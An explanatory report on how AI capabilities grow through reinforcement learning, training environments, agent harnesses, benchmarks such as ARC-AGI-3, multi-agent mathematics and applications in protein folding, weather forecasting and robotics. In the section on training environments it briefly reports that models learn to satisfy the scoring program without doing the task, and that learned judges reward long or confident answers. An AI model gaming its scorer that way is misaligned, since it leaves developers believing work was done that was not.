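Reinforcement learning for reasoning started with mathematics and code because their answers are easy to check. Ho and Berg found that only about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain from reasoning, and most improved by more than five percentage points. Those that barely improved included a test of creative writing and a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly saw little improvement in personal writing and editing with an early version of o1. Questions with definite answers are overrepresented in benchmarks, so the share of work that benefits is probably smaller than 90%.

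Training on mathematics does not reliably improve other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved the Qwen model's coding but not all of its other scores. Training on worked solutions caused broader losses than reinforcement learning did, especially for Gemma. These results give little support to the idea that skill in mathematics will turn into general competence, though the models were small and the training short.

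Developers have therefore tried to extend the range of tasks they can score. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off between scoring only the final result, which takes little compute but gives a weak signal, and using a learned model to score each step, which gives more guidance but needs compute of its own. A learned judge also makes mistakes that training will reinforce. If it favors long or confident answers, the model learns to write them. For health questions, Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data. That can raise quality without an automatic check, but it depends on expert time, which is harder to scale than compute.

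### What training environments cost

Reinforcement learning for practical work uses environments in place of mathematics problems. An environment is a simulated workplace in which the model acts and a program scores the outcome. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build environments. It reports growing demand for environments that imitate office work, such as updating customer records, filing reports and editing spreadsheets.

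The sums are large in total but modest for each environment. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year, according to a September 2025 press report that Barber and Denain cite. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of an imitation website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would total several million dollars.

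Using an environment can cost more than building it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example with 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. The compute for that task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and would benefit if laboratories paid more for them, but the arithmetic is sound. If a website built as an environment costs $20,000 and supports 100 tasks, it adds $200 to the cost of each, less than half the compute cost of a single run.

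Money is therefore unlikely to limit the spread to office work. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about quality. Models learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and preventing this takes many rounds of testing and repair. Standards also become harder to maintain as more people build tasks.

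## Tools and software built around a fixed model

In reinforcement-learning environments, a model practices using tools while its weights are still changing. After training, a harness connects the finished model to real tools. A language model can only read and write tokens, so it can't open a file, run a program or look up a price by itself. The harness turns some of the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

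### One task, step by step

Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code. The owner gives the problem to a coding agent, a model running inside a harness.

1. The harness puts together the context, meaning everything the model will read. It includes general instructions, a list of available tools and the owner's description of the fault.
2. The model proposes an action by writing a short request in a set format, for example to search the shop's code for the word "discount".
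3. The harness recognises the request, runs the search on an isolated computer, and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and proposes the next action, such as opening a file or changing two lines of it.
5. A check accepts or rejects the change. Here the harness runs the shop's test suite, and if a test fails, the error message goes into the context and the model tries again.
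6. The model writes notes on what it has tried. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction.

The loop ends when the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so if the harness deletes the notes, nothing from this task carries over to the next.

### What each part adds

Search gives the model facts that are newer than its training text or too obscure for it to have learned. It also brings in any mistakes the web pages contain.

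A model may make mistakes when it multiplies two twelve-digit numbers token by token, but if it can run code, it can write a one-line program to calculate the answer correctly. It can also write programs that test its own understanding of a problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played an unfamiliar maze game when it could run code. It first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict how the guards would patrol. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

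A proof checker such as Lean is stricter than a test suite. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, but Lean accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted to prove, but they don't have to check the proof themselves.

Memory carries results from one part of a long job to the next. The simplest form is the context itself. When it overflows, the harness can cut off the oldest part, summarise it, or store it elsewhere. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who wrote the winning paper in the ARC Prize's 2026 contest, chose to store it elsewhere. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their system keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code.

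A team of agents consists of several copies of a model, each with its own context. The copies can follow different ideas at the same time, and one can criticise another's work without having read the reasoning that led to it. Running several copies costs more than running one, and the copies have to exchange messages. They also tend to have the same weaknesses because their weights are identical.

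### How checks change reliability

Long tasks are hard for agents because small error rates accumulate. If a task has n steps, each goes wrong with probability ε, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 100 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now suppose that checks catch and repair a share r of the errors. The chance becomes

(1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ

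If r is 0.9, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. A 1,000-step task would then succeed about as often as a 100-step task without checks. A second, equally good independent check would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps to 99%.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of one another and of the checks. In practice, neither assumption holds exactly. Dependence between errors and checks lowers the success rate, but if errors cluster in certain tasks, more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. For example, if half of all tasks are free of errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but 57% of tasks succeed instead of 37%.

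Blind spots in the checks do more damage. Suppose one error in five comes from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it reviews its work, so the check always misses it, and the check catches nine in ten of the other errors. The success rate is then 76%, and repeating the same check can never raise it above 82%. This is why a test suite or a proof checker is more useful than asking the model to review its own work. No check helps much with an action that can't be undone, such as an email already sent.

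### The first attempts to measure the gain

These techniques had received little systematic study until Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many of them on a common scale, compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They relied entirely on published results, looking for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it. Such cases give a lower bound on the gain.

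| Technique | Gain | One-off training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Web browser for answering questions (WebGPT) | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Instruction to think step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Agent that searches a tree of possible actions (LATS) | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
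| Trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Toolformer had 6.7 billion weights but beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. LATS lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems. It tried five options at each of up to eight levels of its search tree and called the model twice for each option, once to act and once to reflect, so it made up to 80 calls instead of one.

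Extra pre-training helps on almost all tasks, however, while each of these figures applies only to particular benchmarks. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model write an essay. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and found some of their results implausible, including a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. They also didn't know how large the techniques' combined gain would be, or whether the gains would hold for larger models. Three of the five techniques in the table involve some extra training, so they don't leave the model strictly fixed.

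### Same model, different harness

Newer studies provide a cleaner test by running the same model in several harnesses. In one, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models and benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most models ran in both a general harness, in which every action is a piece of Python code, and a harness designed for the benchmark.

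In the most extreme cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, which the researchers equate with roughly two years of falling prices. The choice of harness also explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given cost than the choice of model did. Most specialised harnesses improved accuracy, but not for every model. On GAIA, which tests assistants on research tasks, the same change of harness made some models cheaper and more accurate but made others more expensive, less accurate, or both. All of these results depend on the general harness used as the baseline, because a weak baseline makes every alternative look good.

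*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between coding harnesses (also called scaffolds), but the share of tasks that a given model solved differed by at most 8 percentage points. Most of the differences in success rate were small enough to be chance.

The best evidence that elaborate harnesses can add almost nothing comes from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Critics had suspected that METR's simple harnesses understated what models could do with commercial software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models.

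ReAct, the simplest of METR's harnesses, takes an action, shows the model the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5 in both. To see how far chance could explain the differences, it recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

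METR gives some reasons for caution. People mostly use the commercial products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when no user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes kept following its to-do list after the plan had gone wrong. A version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better. But a shortage of tokens does not explain Claude Code's performance, because quadrupling its token budget barely changed the preliminary result.

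These studies conflict less than they appear to. A bad harness can waste a lot of money and lower accuracy somewhat, but METR's simple loops are adequate. They give the model tools, feedback and room to work, and most of the benefit of a harness seems to come from those basics.

### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent case involves memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

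The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful human takes h actions on a level and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero. The main results come from 55 games that the foundation keeps out of public view.

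ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same bare interface. The model can carry forward the notes it writes in its replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness also cut off the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, with less and less of its early experience available.

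The engineers kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, as OpenAI does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its scores use a standard approach so that comparisons between companies are fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published results both with the standard approach and with what it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it.

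| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March, and three other leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Faisal reports the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini, and also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

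Newer models explain most of the rise. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose about 70 points, from 0.2% in March to 70.3% in November, while the interface stayed essentially the same. The adapter accounts for the last 30 points. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's July record to stronger logical reasoning.

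The split could depend on whether the model or the harness changes first. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness adds 55 points, and switching Astra to the adapter then adds 37. If the memory settings change first, they add 25 points for Sol on the public games, and moving to Astra then adds roughly 62. The second calculation probably understates Astra's contribution because it mixes two sets of games, and the public ones are easier. In either order, the newer model accounts for more than half of the gain.

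This is a reason to doubt headlines such as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ only because of the harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38% with much the same settings, even on easier games. The adapter supplies no rules, strategies or tools, so the model still has to discover how each game works.

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning also made little difference to the score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at its lowest setting above none. With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the runs cost less, because the model retained its earlier conclusions and didn't need to work them out again. ARC Prize reports that at the highest setting the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected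 people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

The adapter's score is more useful to a buyer because it is close to what the model can do with its normal memory. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should manage with visible notes alone.

### Harnesses fitted to one benchmark

A harness can also raise a score by containing part of the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early trial in which the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score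 proves.

A system can even do well on ARC-AGI-3 without a language model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps every screen it has reached and the actions that connect them, and tries the most promising untried actions first. With no training, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in a preview version of the benchmark, far more than agents built on leading language models did at the time. Nobody would expect the program to handle a very different task, such as fixing a shop's tax calculation.

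AVO, an agent system from the chip company NVIDIA, used Claude Opus 5 to complete all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model 30.2% on the standard harness. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning setting and test conditions differed. The lower score also comes from the harder hidden set of games.

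NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up the small programs that run on graphics chips, not to play games. In one seven-day run, it tried more than 500 ideas for computing attention and produced versions up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading implementation. For the games, AVO kept its persistent memory of earlier attempts and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. Its interface to the games was partly based on VISTA, an earlier harness for the same benchmark that had also completed every public level with Claude Opus 5. AVO needed 12% fewer actions than VISTA, so its own features probably improved efficiency more than they extended what the model could solve.

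### AlphaEvolve

Some harnesses aim at problems that nobody has solved. Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as a system that improves computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution. It has four main parts:

- an evaluator, which the user writes, that runs a candidate program and gives it one or more scores
- a database of earlier programs and their scores
- a prompt builder, which picks some promising programs from the database and shows them to the models
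- two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer and better ones

The user supplies a working program and marks the parts that may change. The models propose edits, the evaluator scores each edited program, and the good ones go into the database, which is used to build the next prompts. The database is designed to keep some variety, because a program that scores poorly now may contain an idea that later helps produce a better one.

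AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of that kind, from 1969, took 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

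On two of the mathematical tasks, results got worse when DeepMind removed the system's evolutionary loop or used only a small language model, so both the harness and the model contributed. Google did not release the code or fully report how much compute each discovery took. The method works only where a program can score the candidates, which excludes most scientific questions that need a laboratory.

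### The agents that solved Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's system from September 2026 was much larger. Its agents worked on whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The agents proved that a smooth flow can break down, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

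OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company assembled the system. Each agent was a copy of an unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. It gave some groups versions of the problem in which they had to prove that flows stay smooth, and gave others versions in which they had to show that a flow can break down.

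People steered the work at several points. OpenAI launched the agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones on September 1. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved one of the easier problems, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the best target, moved agents to it from the other problems and showed them the solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them on to other groups. The group that succeeded had received some of these ideas. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean, which verified it.

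The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Spread over 10,000 agents, that would be 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. At $15 per million tokens, the output would cost about $2 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

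OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or design, the exact cost, or the rules by which agents shared work. There is also no comparison run with 1,000 agents, or with an older model in the same system, so outsiders cannot tell how much the teamwork added. OpenAI swapped in a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the model was not fixed.

The agents also had earlier work to draw on. Scientific American points to several years of work on the problem by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, has complained that OpenAI started its effort after hearing about the pair's unpublished results. OpenAI confirms that rumours prompted the effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from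 the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### Gains that the next model absorbs

Newer models soon match much of the improvement that a harness provides. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best verified result on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, came from a harness that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% at $30 per puzzle, while the best model without such a harness scored 37.6% at $2.20. Seven months later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, scored 60.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, both above the Poetiq harness's earlier score.

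The same has happened with broader ideas. Asking a model to think step by step began as a prompting trick, and OpenAI later trained this behavior into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harness research will keep moving into the models. Surplus machinery can even hurt performance. ARC Prize notes that one prize-winning entry in the first round of its 2026 contest scored best with all of its extra machinery switched off.

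Training can replace only some of what a harness does. Models can learn habits such as planning, note-taking and checking their work, and GPT-6 Astra already writes many of the tools it needs. But training cannot teach a model about events that have not happened yet, and however good a model becomes at mathematics, a proof checker still gives people a reason to trust the result that does not depend on the model. The parts of a harness that supply new information or independent checks should keep their value, and a stronger model may make better use of them.

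Harnesses and models may also become harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues observed that Claude models did exceptionally well inside Claude Code. They suspect, but cannot show, that a company gains by training a model in the harness its customers will use. They expect harnesses to stay important or become more so, but acknowledge that harnesses could become less important if future models build whatever software they need. Their data cover too short a period to show whether harnesses have been improving.

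## The same components in biology, weather forecasting and robotics

The agents that solved Navier–Stokes worked in text and code, but attention and gradient descent work on any data that developers can turn into vectors, including atoms, air temperatures and the joints of a robot arm. If the standard components do well on such data, some of the progress they can still bring lies in fields where people have only begun to use them. But progress in language is weak evidence about progress elsewhere if each field needs its own architecture.

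### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its designers used attention but added several parts for this one problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, single out three:

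- Multiple sequence alignments. Before the network runs, software finds related proteins in databases and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
- Pair representations. The network keeps a vector for every pair of amino acids, as well as one for each amino acid. A chain of 500 has 250,000 pairs.
- Triangle updates. The network revises its entry for amino acids i and j by looking at the entries for i and k and for k and j, for every possible k. If i is close to k and k is close to j, then i and j can't be far apart. A chain of 500 has 125 million such combinations.

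AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. It processes the alignments more simply and produces the final structure by diffusion, starting from random atom positions. It keeps the pair representations and triangle operations, so it is still a specialised design.

SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues built at Apple, drops all three parts and uses ordinary transformer layers. It learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the software mixes the true atom positions x with random noise ε:

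x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished structure. The network takes the mixture and the amino-acid sequence as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, it starts from noise and follows its predictions in small steps. AlphaFold 2 has special layers that ensure rotating a protein doesn't change its predicted shape. SimpleFold learns this from randomly rotated training structures.

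The table gives the average TM-score, which measures how well the overall predicted shape matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder test.

| Model | Alignments | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | no | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
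| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The larger SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier test and 85% on the harder one. The comparison doesn't include AlphaFold 3.

ESMFold and SimpleFold both replace the alignments with the output of a language model trained on protein sequences. They score about the same, although only ESMFold has triangle updates. AlphaFold 2's lead on hard proteins therefore probably comes more from the alignments, which provide extra information about the protein, than from its unusual layers. But alignments alone are not enough, since RoseTTAFold, an early rival that also used them, scored only 0.654 on CASP14.

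A bigger reservation about SimpleFold is its training data, which consisted of about 160,000 structures measured in laboratories and nearly 9 million predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. Training on those predictions is a form of distillation, and AlphaFold 2 had no earlier model of similar quality to learn from. SimpleFold's results show that an ordinary transformer can absorb much of what a specialised model has learned, but not that it could have learned as much from the laboratory structures alone.

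One clear advantage of SimpleFold's general design is that it can generate several plausible shapes for the same sequence, which matters because real proteins move. SimpleFold had no extra training for this purpose, but its estimates of how much a protein's shape varies had a correlation of 0.44 with detailed physical simulations, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2.

### Learned weather forecasts

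A conventional weather forecast comes from a supercomputer that solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A deep-learning model instead takes the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points all over the globe and predicts the same quantities a few hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 rounds.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes three well-known AI weather models. GraphCast is a graph neural network, in which linked points exchange vectors. Pangu-Weather is a transformer with separate versions for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 31-hour forecast needs only three steps. FuXi is a series of transformer-based models. The designers adapted all three to a globe but did not build in any laws of physics.

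All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The training years, 1979 to 2017, contain about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals, each covering about a million grid points.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared these three systems with the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely considered the best physics-based model. For ordinary weather in 2020, all three predicted wind better than the ECMWF model at nearly all forecast ranges, and GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature better at most. But when a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, the physics-based model was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every range. These cases included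 162,751 heat records. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each location's forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with anything beyond their training data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, offer a different explanation. The models that Zhang's group tested were trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 40 °C and an 80% chance of 34 °C, that average is 35.2 °C. A model trained this way would seldom forecast a record even if it had learned the odds perfectly. The physics-based model computes one possible course of the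 weather rather than an average, so its forecast can reach 40 °C.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They used two Google DeepMind systems. GenCast generates its forecasts by diffusion. WeatherNext 2 trains directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most x, y is the temperature that occurred, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecast gets a low score by putting its probability near the temperature that occurred. The score does not force forecasts towards the average.

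The table shows results for temperatures over land in 2022. The corrected ensemble is ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical adjustment. The first two rows are for forecasts three days ahead.

| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS | baseline | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in forecasting whether a heat record falls | baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
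| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The learned systems also beat the physics-based one at every range tested, from 12 hours to five days. The correction closes the gap in the last row but not in the other two, partly because it makes the ensemble predict too many records.

For heat, the earlier failure seems to have come mainly from the training objective and how people compared the forecasts. Newer networks fixed it without physical laws. Wessel's group tested only heat in one year, so the result doesn't settle the question for wind or cold. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which learned models track tropical cyclones better than physics-based models but underestimate the strength of the most extreme storms.

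Learned forecasting also still depends on physics for its starting conditions. Every forecast in Wessel's comparison started from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, which a physics-based system produces from scattered observations. Systems that forecast directly from observations have only begun to appear.

### How a robot model turns images into movements

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the use of language models in robotics to 2022, when Google's SayCan used one to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps. Separate software moved the robot. In 2023 Google researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to write out the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. They called this system, RT-2, a vision-language-action model. Its largest version issued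 only one to three commands per second.

π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, built at the company Physical Intelligence, shows how such models work now. It has about 5 billion weights. Most of them come from Gemma 3, an open Google model that already understood text and images. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". A smaller transformer, the action expert, attends to the larger model's internal vectors and produces the next 50 movement commands. Most of the robots in the tests execute 50 commands per second, so this is a plan for one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before the model supplies a new plan.

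The action expert uses flow matching, as SimpleFold does, because averaging different solutions can cause errors here too. If half the human demonstrators reached around a glass on the left and half on the right, the average path would hit the glass. Flow matching lets the model generate one of the two paths instead.

Some prompts also include a picture, drawn by a separate image-generation model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues mainly contribute a way to train on more varied data, and they state that they do not aim to propose a new architecture.

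### Success on unfamiliar tasks

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never performed them. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms and succeeded in 80% of attempts, although all the folding data came from other robots. Ten expert human operators, trying the task with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%.

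π0.7 had more trouble with long new tasks. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could follow a person's spoken-style instructions one step at a time. A second model, trained on those instructions, then guided the robot about as well as the person had. The researchers also concede that with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new.

Other tests give much lower figures. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier model from the same company, succeeded in 24% of attempts at unseen tasks in simulation. On tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for fitting a ring onto a square peg. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success rate at 12% on household tasks, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, an older set of simulated tasks. These figures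 measure different things, and scores have risen quickly since.

Much of the rise comes from general language models, which control a robot by writing code or specifying gripper positions. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led the benchmark from Chen, Chen and colleagues' *RoboDojo* (2026), ahead of dedicated models such as π0.5. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

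In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a task five times in simulation, then used its notes and code in ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But across all the models tested, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

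These models are also slow. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best one finishes about one in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the success rate could reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but three months is a short record for a one-year projection. Google DeepMind is still developing dedicated robotics models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the company's most capable vision-language-action model to date.

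### Whether robots lack data or design

Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, and performance on new tasks fell substantially. Removing a random fifth did much less harm, so variety mattered more than quantity.

They also trained models to fold laundry on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the human demonstrations, and on all of them. A model trained without labels could get worse as they added poorer demonstrations, but one trained with labels for each demonstration's speed, quality and mistakes kept improving. When using this second model, the operator asks for top quality and no mistakes. More data therefore helps if the training method accounts for differences in its quality.

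*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) puts more weight on the training method. Its model, VLAct, received an extra stage of pre-training and scored 82.5% on long tasks under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 47.5% for a baseline without that stage. Each task was attempted only ten times, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement came from training, which is a change at the third of the five levels, not the fifth.

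The results for language models support the same conclusion. Playground finds that a model's skill at coding mostly predicts its skill with robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra's robotics rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, this multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground suggests that OpenAI probably trained the model specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this.

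Some researchers doubt that such training will be enough. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University says that picking up a mug involves geometry, motion and contact, which he considers far more complex than predicting a word (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). LeCun and others are pursuing a rival approach based on world models, which predict the consequences of actions.

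### What separates the three fields

Of the three fields, weather forecasting offers the best conditions for learning. Developers have decades of consistent global data and can check every forecast against the weather that followed. They can test a new model on past years without putting anyone at risk. Once people rely on the forecasts, a missed heatwave can lead to deaths, but a weather service can run a learned model alongside its existing one until it trusts the results.

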